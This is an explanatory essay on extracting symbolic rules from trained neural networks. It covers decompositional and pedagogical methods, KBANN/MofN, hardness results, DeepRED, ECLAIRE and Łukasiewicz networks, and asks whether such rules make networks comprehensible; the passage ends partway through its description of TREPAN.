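# Extracting Symbolic Rules from Neural Networks: Does It Make Them Comprehensible?

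## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Rule extraction is a family of machine learning methods that take a trained neural network and return logical rules describing what the network computes. For example, a network that has learned to decide on loans might yield the rule "if the applicant has a steady job and has never defaulted, then approve". In *Rule Extraction*, Zhou (2004) traces the field to the end of the 1980s, when Stephen Gallant built expert systems that used a neural network as their knowledge base. Gallant wanted such systems to explain their inferences, so he wrote a routine that extracted rules from a simple network.

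Extracting rules from networks was attractive mainly because rules might be easier to understand. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, complained that humans usually can't understand what networks learn. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, thought that compact sets of symbolic rules were a promising way to solve this problem. Whether they do solve it depends on several separate claims, and some terms are needed to state them.

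### Units, weights and activations

A neural network consists of simple computing elements called units. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and then adds one more number, the bias. In the simplest kind of unit the output is 1 if the total is above zero and 0 if it is not:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b > 0, otherwise 0

Some authors leave out the bias and compare the weighted sum with a threshold instead. This is equivalent, since a bias of −3 has the effect of a threshold of 3. The unit's output is its activation. In most networks activations are graded rather than just 0 or 1, because training proceeds by small adjustments and a graded output shows whether an adjustment helped. Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, one or more hidden layers each compute on the previous layer's output, and the output layer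 gives the answer. Training changes the weights and biases until the answers on a set of examples are mostly right, and whatever the network has learned is stored in those weights and biases.

Suppose a single unit decides on loans using four inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: steady job, owns a home, has savings, has defaulted before. Training has left weights of 2, 2, 2 and −5 and a bias of −3. An applicant with a job and savings but no home or past default gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and the unit approves the loan. An applicant with only a job gets 2 − 3 = −1 and is refused. An applicant with all three advantages and a past default gets 6 − 5 − 3 = −2 and is also refused.

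A patient reader can work out this unit's behaviour on paper, but its weights and bias are a poor guide to it. A unit with weights 1.3, 1.9, 1.6 and −6.2 and a bias of −2.4 looks quite different, yet it makes the same decision as this one on each of the sixteen possible applicants. Hidden layers make a network much harder to understand. A network with 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and one output has 221 weights and biases, and a weight leading into a hidden unit can't be interpreted by itself, because its effect on the answer depends on the weight leading out of that unit and on the outputs of the other hidden units.

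Engineers had met the problem in practice. Luke Muehlhauser gathered some of their complaints in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI. He quotes Rodvold, who wrote in 1999 that developers learn little about why a network produced a given result from inspecting its weights and connections. He also quotes Kurd, who in 2005 described a network's behaviour as "scattered across its weights and links with little meaning to an observer".

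### Rules and rule languages

A rule is a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, then this output follows". The conditions are the rule's predicates, and the rule language settles which predicates may appear and how they may combine. Propositional logic, the commonest choice, has yes-or-no statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". In that language the loan unit becomes three rules, with refusal as the answer when none of them applies:

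- If steady job and owns a home and no past default, then approve.
- If steady job and has savings and no past default, then approve.
- If owns a home and has savings and no past default, then approve.

A language that also has M-of-N rules, which fire when at least M of N listed conditions are true, needs only one rule: if at least two of job, home and savings are present and there is no past default, approve. The difference is small here but grows very quickly. A single rule that requires at least 10 of 20 conditions becomes 184,756 rules of ten conditions each if conditions within a rule can only be combined with "and". Both versions describe exactly the same function, so the readability of a network's rules depends partly on the language chosen to write them in.

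Propositional logic suits networks that sort cases into classes. Zhou lists other languages: fuzzy rules, whose conditions can hold to a degree; finite automata, for networks that process sequences; and regression rules, for networks that output a quantity.

### Kinds of extraction, and the criteria for judging it

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, supplied the classification that most later authors have used. They worried that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some way to explain their outputs, and they sorted the existing rule-extraction techniques by how much of the network's internal structure each one uses.

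Decompositional methods extract rules from each unit and then combine them into rules for the whole network. For the loan unit, such a method would use the numbers 2, 2, 2, −5 and −3 to search for sets of inputs that push the total above zero. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and look for rules that lead directly from inputs to outputs. Such a method would submit applicants to the loan unit, record the decisions and learn rules from them, without looking at the weights. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN is a pedagogical method that queries the network to grow a decision tree, a branching series of questions in which every path from the top to an answer amounts to a rule. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches, for instance by using the weights to find out which inputs matter and queries to find out how they matter. Tickle and colleagues later added a fourth category, compositional,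 mainly for methods that extract automata from networks with feedback connections, since these methods neither work unit by unit nor treat the network as a black box.

The survey also set out four criteria for the rules themselves, which Zhou defines as follows.

- Accuracy is the share of test cases that the rules classify correctly.
- Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the rules agree with the network, right or wrong.
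- Consistency holds when rules extracted under different training sessions give the same classifications.
- Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

The last criterion, comprehensibility, is odd because the other three concern what the rules do, whereas this one uses a count of symbols to stand in for a fact about readers. We want to know how well a person given the rules can predict, explain or correct the behaviour they describe, and only a test on people can settle that. Short rules may well be easier to follow, but a short rule about a quantity that nobody recognises scores as well on this criterion as an equally short rule about savings.

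### Why safety researchers cared

Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, reviewed the motives for extraction given in the 1995 survey. The first was explanation to users, followed closely by transparency, by which he meant that people can access a system's internal states and interpret them unambiguously. He thought transparency mandatory before networks were used in air traffic control, power plants or surgery. Rules might also help an experienced user predict where a network will fail on unfamiliar cases, or notice a region of possible inputs that the training data barely covered. They might also reveal unnoticed relationships in the data.

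Testing alone cannot do this, because nobody can try every input. A commenter on *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, the forum thread that accompanied Muehlhauser's post, gave the example of quicksort, a standard program for sorting lists. It will almost certainly look fast when tested on a thousand large random lists, but it is very slow on rare lists, and an attacker who examines the program can construct one. Another participant replied that competent testers do not test only at random and would soon have found the slow case. That is a fair reply for quicksort, whose weakness is well known, but it is less reassuring for a network, because the testers do not know beforehand what kinds of input will cause problems.

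Muehlhauser described logic-based systems as typically the more transparent alternative. Their knowledge consists of written statements with precise meanings, which an engineer can examine and check for contradictions. In some cases, engineers can also formally verify the system, which means proving mathematically that it meets a specification. He listed flight control, rail control, pacemakers and compilers among the areas where engineers had verified software in whole or in part. But logic-based methods were used much less than statistical ones. Rule extraction looked like a way to connect the two, and MIRI's post cites a 2005 proposal by Taylor to extract rules that refer to concepts people find intuitive and then run formal safety analyses on the rules. Muehlhauser called such methods "still fairly primitive" and not yet widely used.

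Extracting rules from a network does not by itself prove anything about the network. Diederich compared extraction to decompiling a program, which he considered about halfway to verification because it gives the engineer something to compare with the specification. A proof about the rules applies to the network only to the extent that the rules match it. Fox warned in 1993, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, that a formal guarantee is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the hazards.

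Muehlhauser closed with doubts, and the one about scale matters most here. He wrote that a logical system with 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayes net with 200 nodes, but he was unsure whether the same would hold for 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them. It is not a neural network, and its nodes often stand for things with names. He hesitated because one can at least query a Bayes net about what it "believes" concerning some X, which may not be possible with the logical system. A commenter objected that this assumes a node that corresponds exactly to X, while with logical rules one can ask what they prove about X. Another commenter pointed out that Bayes nets answer many questions that belong to no single node, such as how probable A is given B. Neither commenter settled whether a person could follow a system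 with 100,000 rules or nodes.

Diederich observed that extraction techniques, especially those that learn from examples, tend to produce many rules with many conditions, and that such large rule sets offer "limited or no explanation capability". Length is less of an obstacle for a theorem prover than for a reader. Taylor's plan could in principle succeed with a rule set that no person could understand, provided that its predicates connect with the terms of the safety specification. So a rule set might be useful for verification without making the network comprehensible to anyone.

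### The argument in four premises

The claim that rule extraction makes a network's behaviour comprehensible needs all of the following.

1. The chosen rule language can express what the network computes at a manageable size.
2. Some procedure can find rules that agree with the network where it matters.
3. People can understand those rules, both their structure and their predicates.
4. Whoever understands the rules thereby understands the network.

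Everything in (1) depends on how long the rules are. Any network with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output can be described exactly by rules, since a table of all its outputs is a set of rules. With 20 inputs, that table has 1,048,576 rows, which is too long to serve as an explanation. An explanation must be much shorter, and whether a short enough description exists depends on the network and, as the M-of-N case showed, on the language in which the rules are written.

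Even if a short description exists, finding it may be hard. Zhou reports a result by Golea that extracting rules from trained networks is in many cases NP-hard. No known method for NP-hard problems is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists expect that none will be found. Practical procedures therefore only approximate the network. The words "where it matters" are in (2) because a rule set can agree with a network on 99 cases in 100 and differ on the one that causes an accident.

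People have assumed (3) far more often than they have tested it. Stan's *Symbols and Neurons* reviewed 273 studies of symbolic explanation for deep learning published between January 2017 and June 2025. Rule sets and decision trees were still the dominant form of explanation, and few studies had human subjects. Rules that are easy to read can also mislead. One participant in the 2013 thread argued against showing source code to security reviewers, because the names of variables and functions suggest what the code is for and reviewers then stop checking what it does. A predicate with a familiar name could have the same effect. If a rule mentions "savings" but the quantity it refers to only tends to accompany savings, a reader who understands the rule will still be wrong about the network.

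In the last premise, "understanding the network" may mean being able to predict what it will do or knowing how it does it. Rules learned from queries help with prediction. They give the conditions under which an answer appears, but Diederich notes that extracted rules seldom apply one after another as the steps of a calculation would. Zhou makes the related point that rules more accurate than the network they came from may be an excellent replacement for it but cannot show how it works. Prediction may be enough for a user who wants to anticipate loan decisions, but it probably isn't for an engineer who needs to know what will happen on inputs that nobody has tried.

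### Modular design, and an objection

Extraction starts from a trained network. A different approach is to make the system easier to understand from the start by dividing it into modules, parts with dense connections inside and only a narrow interface to the rest. The argument for modules has three steps: designers can divide the work of an intelligent system in this way; a person can then study, test or replace one module without having to keep the others in mind; and knowledge of the modules and their interfaces adds up to knowledge of the whole. If the second step holds, maintenance should also be easier, because a repair to one module should not cause trouble in another.

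Versions of this appear in the discussion of Muehlhauser's post. One commenter expected that tools for building "succinct, orthogonal, modular, formalized systems" would give much more transparent results than tools for training neural networks. Another described formal verification as proving that each component does its job, then proving that the combination does its job if the components do. Much depends on the second proof, because components that each meet their specification can still interact badly if the specifications left something out.

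The objection is that cognition may not divide neatly into modules. Perception, language or general reasoning may need integrated circuits, meaning circuits whose parts depend on one another so densely that they can't be explained part by part. A system forced into modules would then be less capable, or its modules would exchange so much information that the divisions no longer made the system easier to understand. A participant in the thread came close to this objection by asking how sure Muehlhauser was that a transparent program could be powerful enough for the advanced AI he had in mind. The participant didn't argue that it couldn't be, and nobody there answered the question.

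Muehlhauser himself described the human brain as mostly a black box and said that complex solutions produced by evolution, in nature or in a computer, tend not to be transparent. This supports the objection only slightly. Evolution does not select for designs that people can follow, so the opacity of its products does not show that the same abilities require an opaque design. The objection also matters for rule extraction. If the computation in a trained network is integrated in this sense, a decompositional method that describes units one at a time may miss what they do together, and there may be no rule set of manageable size for any method to find.

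## Reading rules directly from the weights

Decompositional methods begin with single units. Whether the first premise holds depends on how long the rules for one unit are and how their length changes when the network has many units.

### Searching for sufficient inputs

Consider a unit with five yes-or-no inputs, A to E. Its weights are 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 0.1 and −0.1, and its bias is −3, so it fires when the weighted sum of the inputs exceeds 3. Any two of A, B and C contribute at least 3.9, and E can take away only 0.1, so the unit fires whenever at least two of them are on. One alone contributes at most 2.1, and D can add only 0.1, which is too little to make it fire. The unit therefore computes exactly "at least 2 of A, B and C", and D and E don't affect its output.

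Subset search finds this mechanically. The program first checks whether switching on any single input guarantees that the unit fires, whatever the other inputs are. A fails because the sum is only 2.0 when the other inputs have their least favourable setting. The program then tries pairs, and A with B, A with C, and B with C each guarantee firing. A larger set such as A, B and D adds nothing, since it contains a pair that already suffices. The search returns three rules, one for each pair.

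This is quick with five inputs. In general, though, a rule can require an input to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it, so a unit with 20 inputs has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible rules. The signs of the weights narrow the search. An input with a positive weight can help the unit fire only by being on, and one with a negative weight only by being off, so a rule need only include each input in its useful state or leave it out. That still leaves 2²⁰, or about a million, candidates, and the number doubles with each additional input, passing 10¹⁵ at 50 inputs.

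The early methods all faced this problem. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers and dated the first extraction method to 1988, the year Gallant published his connectionist expert systems. Saito and Nakano extracted rules from a medical diagnosis network that same year, and Fu followed with the KT algorithm, which searches for sufficient subsets and uses the signs of the weights to narrow the search. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) reports that every implementation of subset search relied on some shortcut. Saito and Nakano allowed no more than four conditions per rule, but still got more than 400 rules for just one of their network's 23 output units. The limit also reduces accuracy, because a unit that needs five inputs before it fires yields no rules.

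Towell and Shavlik wrote their own version, SUBSET, to compare with the method they were proposing. It first looks for sets of positively weighted inputs whose total weight exceeds the unit's threshold. For each positive set, it then looks for sets of negatively weighted inputs strong enough to cancel it. The resulting rule requires every input in the positive set to be on and at least one input in each cancelling set to be off. SUBSET stops after finding a fixed number of sets, so its rules may cover only part of what the unit does.

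### KBANN and the MofN method

The KBANN system's method for extracting rules depends on how the network was built. KBANN starts with rules written by experts, which may be incomplete or wrong, and builds a network from them. Each conclusion in the rules becomes a unit, and each condition becomes a heavily weighted link into that unit. KBANN also adds many links with weights near zero so that training can pick up conditions the experts left out. Ordinary training on examples then adjusts all the weights. The last stage, called MofN, turns the trained network back into rules.

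MofN assumes that after training every unit is almost fully on or almost fully off. It also assumes that training has not changed what the units stand for, so that a unit that began as "binding site present" can keep that name in the extracted rules. Towell and Shavlik examined their networks and found that meanings were usually stable, although they cite earlier work by Sutton suggesting that this may not hold in general. If a network starts from random weights, its hidden units have no names to begin with.

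The procedure has six steps, which the unit with inputs A to E can illustrate.

1. Cluster the weights. The program repeatedly merges the two closest groups until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other. The weights 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 form one group, and 0.1 and −0.1 form another.
2. Replace each weight by the average of its group. A, B and C now have weight 2.0, and D and E have weight 0.
3. Eliminate groups that do not matter. The program drops a group if no setting of its inputs could change whether the unit fires. It also silences each group in turn on every training example, and drops those whose absence never changes the unit's response. D and E go.
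4. Re-optimise the biases. Steps 1 to 3 may have shifted the point at which units fire, so the program freezes the weights and retrains the biases alone.
5. Write each unit as a rule with weights. Here the rule is: fire if 2.0 × (the number of A, B and C that are on) exceeds 3.
6. Simplify where possible. Here the result is "at least 2 of A, B and C".

Grouping the inputs saves time because the program can treat those in a group as interchangeable, considering only how many are on, not which ones. Clustering takes time proportional to the square of the number of links into a unit, while subset search takes exponential time.

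Real units are often less tidy. In Towell and Shavlik's example, a unit fires when 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. MofN rewrites this as three rules, so the unit fires if at least two of the first group are true, at least one of the first group and two of the second, or all three of the second. If simplifying would take more than five rules, MofN keeps the weighted sum.

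They tested the system on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where gene expression begins. The data consisted of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. Each sequence was 57 nucleotides long, which gave the network 228 inputs. The starting rules, taken from the biological literature, required exact matches and classified none of the sequences as promoters. The second problem was to find splice junctions, the boundaries where cells cut superfluous DNA out of a gene's message when making a protein. They used 1,000 sequences of 60 nucleotides, and the starting rules classified 61% of them correctly.

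SUBSET extracted 322 rules with 1,582 conditions from the promoter networks and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions from the splice-junction networks. These rules matched the networks' outputs on 87% and 86% of the training examples. MofN's rules matched on 99% and 93%, with fewer rules than the experts' original set and about as many conditions. On promoter sequences not used in training, the MofN rules were significantly more accurate than SUBSET's and than those of three symbolic programs, which learn or revise rules without a network. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the networks'. On splice junctions, the networks, the MofN rules and the two symbolic programs tested there were about equally accurate.

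Despite their high overall agreement with the networks, the MofN rules usually did not reproduce the networks' mistakes. When a network gave a wrong answer on a training example, the rules gave the same answer only 31% of the time for splice junctions and 10% for promoters. Towell and Shavlik argue that extraction removes many small weights that had fitted chance patterns in the training data, which would explain why the rules were sometimes more accurate than the network. This helps someone who wants a good classifier, but it makes the rules a poor guide to where the network goes wrong.

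The promoter rules are only partly M-of-N rules. MofN extracted nine from a network trained on all the examples. The main rule is that a promoter has two binding sites, and the other eight define the sites. One requires any three of five nucleotides at given positions, which a biologist could check by eye. But five of the eight are still weighted sums. To apply one, the reader counts the matches to between two and four patterns, multiplies each count by a number such as 3.8 or −1.5, and compares the total with a threshold. Towell and Shavlik concede that the rules are "somewhat murky" but point out that the network had about 3,000 links. The rules are a large improvement on that, partly because MofN allows them to include weighted sums.

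They also list the need for starting rules as a limitation. If those rules lack a term that the problem needs, training tends to change what an existing unit represents to make up for it, and the unit's original name becomes misleading. Adding spare hidden units avoids this, but those units have no assigned meaning.

### How size depends on the language

Better search can't always make the rule sets from subset methods small, because some functions need a huge number of "and" rules. For example, "at least 10 of 20" needs 184,756. The function is true whenever exactly ten inputs are on, so some rule must cover each such case. If that rule required fewer than ten of those inputs to be on, it would also cover a case with only those fewer inputs on, where the function is false. The rule must therefore require all ten, so every choice of ten inputs needs its own rule.

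The parity function, which is true when an odd number of inputs are on, is worse. A correct rule has to mention every input, because flipping an unmentioned one would reverse the answer while the rule still applied. Each rule therefore covers only one combination of input values, and parity of 20 inputs needs 524,288 rules with 20 conditions each.

A small network can compute whether an odd number of its 20 inputs are on. It has 20 hidden units, with weights and biases set so that the first fires when at least one input is on, the second when at least two are on, and so on. The weights from the hidden units to the output unit alternate between +1 and −1, starting with +1. If seven inputs are on, the first seven hidden units fire and their contributions add up to 1; if eight are on, they add up to 0. With an output bias of −0.5, the network gives the correct answer for every input. It has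 441 weights and biases in all.

Both functions can be written more briefly if rules can use conditions of the form "at least M of these N" in addition to "and" and "not". The table compares these rules with rules built only from "and" and "not".

| Function | Rules with "and" and "not" only | Rules that can also count |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Exactly 2 of 6 | 15 | 1 |
| At least 10 of 20 | 184,756 | 1 |
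| Parity of 8 | 128 | 4 |
| Parity of 20 | 524,288 | 10 |

The rule for "exactly 2 of 6", the target of the second MONK's problem, combines two counts, "at least 2" and "not at least 3". The MONK's problems are artificial classification tasks that recur throughout this literature. Parity of 20 takes ten rules of the same form, one for each odd number, though one rule would be enough if the rule language included "odd".

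Towell and Shavlik suggest that each problem may have a "natural" language in which its solution is shortest, and that M-of-N rules suit DNA because a protein binds when enough of several possible bonds form. This is plausible for promoters, but it gives no way to find the right language for a network whose task nobody has analysed. A language can also be so rich that the premise becomes trivial. One that allows nested weighted sums can express any network at the network's own size, by copying out the weights. Thrun put this bluntly: "Neural networks are their own best description." The premise is interesting only for languages that people find easier to read than weights, and some functions may have no short description in those languages.

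### Why exact extraction is hard

Rule sets can be long, and even a short one may be hard to find. Golea showed in 1996 that finding the smallest set of "and" rules equivalent to a trained network is NP-hard. The difficulty can be seen in a simple network that encodes satisfiability, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether any setting of the variables meets every constraint in a list, where a constraint might be "x or y or not z". One threshold unit represents each constraint (for the example, weights of 1, 1 and −1 with a bias of 0.5 work), and an output unit fires only when all the constraint units fire.

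Suppose a program could extract an exact set of rules from this network, none of them self-contradictory. The constraints have a solution exactly when the set contains at least one rule, and any rule in it describes a solution. A program that always extracted exact rules quickly whenever the rule set was short would therefore solve the satisfiability problem quickly too. For the same reason, even checking whether a single proposed rule is true of a network is hard in general.

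These statements describe the worst case. Networks trained on loan records or DNA are not built to encode logic puzzles, and many of them may be much easier to describe. KBANN's networks were easier because they began as rules. Unless NP-hard problems turn out to have fast solutions, no method can be both exact and fast on every network. Each method below therefore gives up some exactness, speed or generality.

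### Proving rules about the whole network

Thrun gave up completeness and speed but kept correctness. He argued against unit-by-unit methods, objecting that hidden units in ordinary networks take graded values and represent information jointly, so a single unit often has no clear logical meaning. His validity interval analysis tracks only the range of values each unit can take, without assigning meaning to hidden units.

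The analysis tests a proposed rule by contradiction. It fixes the inputs to the ranges the rule allows, assumes that the network gives the opposite answer, and looks for an inconsistency. The forward phase computes the lowest and highest total that each unit could receive, given the ranges in the layer below. The backward phase uses the ranges in a layer to narrow those in the layer before it. Both phases use linear programming to find the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. The graded activation function is not linear, but it always increases, so the analysis can convert a range of outputs into a range of weighted sums and back. Ranges never widen, and if one becomes empty, the assumed exception is impossible and the rule is proved.

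The unit with inputs A to E again serves as an example, now with inputs that can take any value from 0 to 1. Testing the rule "if A and B are fully on, the unit fires" means setting A and B to 1 and leaving the other inputs free. The lowest possible total is then 2.1 + 1.9 − 0.1 − 3 = 0.9, which is above zero, so assuming that the unit stays off leads to a contradiction and the rule holds. For the rule "if A is fully on, the unit fires", the total can range from −1.0 to 3.1, so the same assumption leads to no contradiction. The backward phase still shows that if A is fully on and the unit is off, B can be at most about 0.53 and C at most 0.5, but it doesn't prove the rule, which is in fact false.

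Thrun found rules by starting from single examples, treating each as a rule that covers one point. The program widens the rule's ranges in small steps for as long as the analysis can prove that the network's answer stays the same. He applied this to a network trained on 8,192 examples to model a five-joint robot arm mounted on a table that it could hit. Under one extracted rule, the arm is safe whenever the second joint's angle is at most 90.5 degrees and the third's is at most 27.3, whatever the other joints' angles. The program had removed eight of the ten bounds it started with, and the rule covered 17.1% of all joint positions.

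Most rules were far more specific. In this network, which had five hidden units, the first ten rules covered 30.2% of the space on average, the first hundred 47.8%, the first thousand 61.6% and the first ten thousand 84.4%. Each rule describes a box with flat sides, but the true boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, so no finite number of rules can cover the space completely. The uncovered positions lie mostly near the boundary, where the arm is close to the table and an operator would most want a rule.

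Thrun's rules are sound, meaning that each one is true of the network, but the analysis can miss true rules. It treats the layers of weights one at a time, so it sometimes allows combinations of activations that cannot occur together and therefore misses a contradiction. Running many linear programs is also slow. But Thrun expected exact rules to matter more in deep networks, where the errors of approximate methods could build up from layer to layer.

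Garcez, Broda and Gabbay proved another soundness result in 2001, for networks with yes-or-no inputs. Their method orders the input combinations and uses the order to skip those whose answer follows from others. For "regular" networks, whose weights ensure that each input always pushes the output in the same direction, they proved the method complete as well as sound, so the rules describe the network exactly. Most trained networks are not regular. A network that computes parity cannot be, because switching an input on raises the output in half the cases and lowers it in the other half. For networks that are not regular, the method extracts rules from the regular parts and combines them in a way that preserves soundness but does not guarantee completeness.

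### Layer-by-layer extraction from deep networks

Nearly all the methods of the 1990s assumed one hidden layer. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that most methods in their review still suit shallow networks. They also found that research declined after the 1990s, before interest returned with deep learning. In their 2016 paper *DeepRED*, Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen reported what they believed to be the first test of rule extraction on networks with several hidden layers.

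DeepRED works backwards from the output. It runs the training examples through the network and records every activation. C4.5, a standard decision-tree learner, then grows a tree that predicts the network's answer from the activations in the last hidden layer. This produces rules such as "if unit 2 is above 0.5 and unit 1 is at most 0.6, then class 1". For each condition in these rules, such as whether unit 2 is above 0.5, C4.5 grows another tree that predicts it from the layer below, and this repeats down to the inputs. DeepRED then substitutes the lower rules into the upper ones until only inputs remain, deleting contradictions and redundant conditions along the way.

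The substitution causes the trouble because it multiplies the rules. If a rule has five conditions and the layer below offers ten ways to satisfy each, the rule becomes 100,000 rules before any deletions, and the next layer multiplies them again. Zilke and colleagues ran DeepRED 141 times on five small networks, with limits of 24 hours and 10,000 megabytes of memory. About 46% of the runs (65) exceeded a limit, and most of these ran out of memory. The largest network, which distinguished handwritten 1s from other digits, had 784 inputs and hidden layers of only ten and five units. DeepRED finished 4 of its 21 runs on this network, and only after a separate procedure had removed inputs the network didn't need.

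Where DeepRED finished, its results were mixed compared with a pedagogical baseline that trained C4.5 on only the inputs and the network's predictions. On an artificial task whose true rules compare one quantity with another, DeepRED's best rule sets were much shorter than the baseline's. On a second artificial task that a decision tree can represent easily, the baseline's rules were shorter and matched the network's predictions more closely.

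DeepRED's clearest advantage over the baseline came on a network built by hand to compute the parity of eight inputs. Given 150 of the 256 possible cases, DeepRED reproduced the function perfectly, while the baseline never did better than chance. The network computes parity in stages, with each unit combining a few values from the layer before, so the examples only need to include every combination of values that each unit can receive. With four inputs, four well-chosen cases out of sixteen can be enough. Looking inside the network helped DeepRED find the rules, but there were still 128 of them, with 1,024 conditions in total, the fewest its rule language allows for this function.

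*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) removed the exponential step. Its method, ECLAIRE, learns a separate set of rules from each hidden layer directly to the network's final answer, instead of chaining rules from layer to layer. For each of these rules, it then learns to predict from the network's inputs when the whole "if" part is true. A rule with five conditions therefore needs one new set of rules instead of five that have to be multiplied together. ECLAIRE then combines the results from all the layers into a single collection.

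With the tree learner Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used, ECLAIRE's running time grows at most in proportion to d × N³ × m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of training examples and m the number of units in the widest layer. An extra layer therefore adds to the time instead of multiplying it. Doubling the number of examples can multiply the time by eight, so large datasets can still take a long time. They tested ECLAIRE on six tasks, including breast cancer prognosis and particle detection, using a 2016 laptop with a six-hour limit per experiment. They report that it consistently produced smaller and more accurate rule sets than DeepRED and an optimised successor to DeepRED, with orders of magnitude less computation.

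This doesn't conflict with the hardness result, because ECLAIRE's task is easier. Like DeepRED, it fits rules to the network's behaviour on a sample of inputs and guarantees nothing about other inputs. Both methods count as decompositional, but they learn from recorded activations rather than the weights, so they miss any exception that never occurs in the training data. ECLAIRE's rules are also less independent, which makes them harder to use. When several rules with different conclusions apply to a case, the majority decides, so a reader can't tell the answer from one matching rule. And since ECLAIRE never connects one hidden layer to the next, its rules don't show the steps by which the network reached its answer.

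### Networks trained to be formulas

Another option is to change the network to make it easier to read. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz retrain a deep network before extracting rules from it. Leandro's *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) constrains training so that the finished network is itself a logical formula.

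The formula belongs to Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). "Not x" has the value 1 − x. The strong form of "x and y" has the value x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative, and "x or y" has the value x + y, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1. When x and y are each 0 or 1, these definitions agree with ordinary logic. Each is a sum limited to the range from 0 to 1, so a unit can compute it directly if its activation function leaves totals in that range unchanged, raises negative totals to 0 and lowers totals above 1 to 1.

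Rules can be read exactly from the weights under strict conditions, starting with every weight being −1, 0 or 1. If p of a unit's weights are 1 and n are −1, a bias of 1 − p makes the unit an "and" of its inputs, with the inputs of weight −1 negated, and a bias of n makes it an "or". For example, a unit for "steady job and savings and no past default" would have weights 1, 1 and −1 and a bias of −1. When every unit has such weights and one of these two biases, composing the units' formulas layer by layer gives a formula that matches the network's output on all inputs, including graded ones.

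The conditions rule out even some simple units. Three weights of 1 with a bias of −1 compute "at least 2 of 3" on yes-or-no inputs, but the conditions require a bias of −2 for an "and" or 0 for an "or". Leandro gives a procedure that rewrites such a unit as smaller ones, keeps the closest match, and measures how close it is. The logic therefore avoids one kind of approximation, but it is awkward for expressing the counting that M-of-N rules handle easily.

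Training normally produces weights like 1.37, and the main practical problem is pushing them to whole numbers, which Leandro calls crystallization. He compares three methods. The first relies on a fast optimiser settling near whole numbers. The second rounds the weights whenever the network computes an answer but adjusts unrounded copies. The third adds a penalty for weights that are not −1, 0 or 1. The second and third always end with whole numbers, but their units usually need the approximate rewriting. Leandro also proves that shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to its output, don't stop a network from being read as rules. The adding unit has exactly two inputs of weight 1, so with a whole-number bias it is an "and", an "or" or a constant. This allows deeper networks, but knowing that an "and" joins two quantities helps little if one of them is unreadable.

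The experiments used six small public datasets. The fast optimiser reached whole-number weights in all ten runs on the third MONK's problem, in nine of ten on heart disease and in none on breast cancer recurrence. Only one formula in all the experiments was exact without rewriting. It came from a run on the third MONK's problem and amounts to "the body is not octagonal and the jacket is not blue". It classified 97.2% of the test cases correctly, against an average of 71.4% over the ten runs.

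Leandro attributes the remaining 2.8% to noise in the labels, probably wrongly, since the designers of the problem added noise only to the training examples. The formula omits the second clause of their definition, which also accepts anyone with a green jacket and a sword. This affects the cases with a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body, which make up 12 of the 432, or 2.8%. The example is a good argument for exact formulas, because anyone who knows the intended rule can see at once what this network failed to learn.

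A formula for heart disease is harder to assess. It uses five of 22 inputs, all established risk indicators, and Leandro reports that it classified 85.0% of 61 test patients correctly. The penalty method produced this formula, but in his results table the method scored 60.0% on the same dataset in all ten runs. He attributes that score to the method collapsing to the same answer for every patient, so the 85% formula cannot be typical of the method's results.

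The constraint on weights seems to reduce accuracy a lot. On the first MONK's problem, with 124 training examples, the best of the three methods averaged 60.0%, where always giving the same answer would score 50%. Towell and Shavlik cite a 1991 comparison in which about two dozen learning programs, given the same number of examples, averaged 88.8% on that problem. On the second problem, the best Łukasiewicz method averaged 70.4% and the 1991 programs averaged 76.3%. The fast optimiser, the only method that produced an exact formula, also scales poorly. Leandro already had to approximate one of its steps on a mushroom dataset with 111 inputs.

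## Rules learned by querying the network, and what fidelity measures

Pedagogical methods run the network without looking at its weights, so they can be applied however many layers it has and whether or not its hidden units represent recognizable concepts. But they don't ensure that the rules reflect how the network calculates its answers. The evidence that the rules describe the network is that both give the same answers. The second premise, that some procedure can find rules that agree with the network where it matters, therefore depends on how one measures agreement.

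### TREPAN

A conventional tree learner such as C4.5 starts with all the training examples, picks the question that best separates the classes, splits the examples by their answers and repeats this within each group. It soon runs short of examples. Four levels of even splits divide 300 examples into 16 groups of about 19, so the choice of questions lower in the tree depends heavily on chance. A trained network removes this shortage because it can label any number of new examples. In TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik use the network as an oracle that answers the learner's queries. The tree grows as follows.

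1. Relabel the data. TREPAN runs the training examples through the network and replaces their labels with the network's answers.
2. Generate queries. At each node it invents further cases until it has at least 1,000. These cases must meet all the conditions on the path down to that node. Within those limits, TREPAN draws each feature at random from that feature's distribution in the training data.
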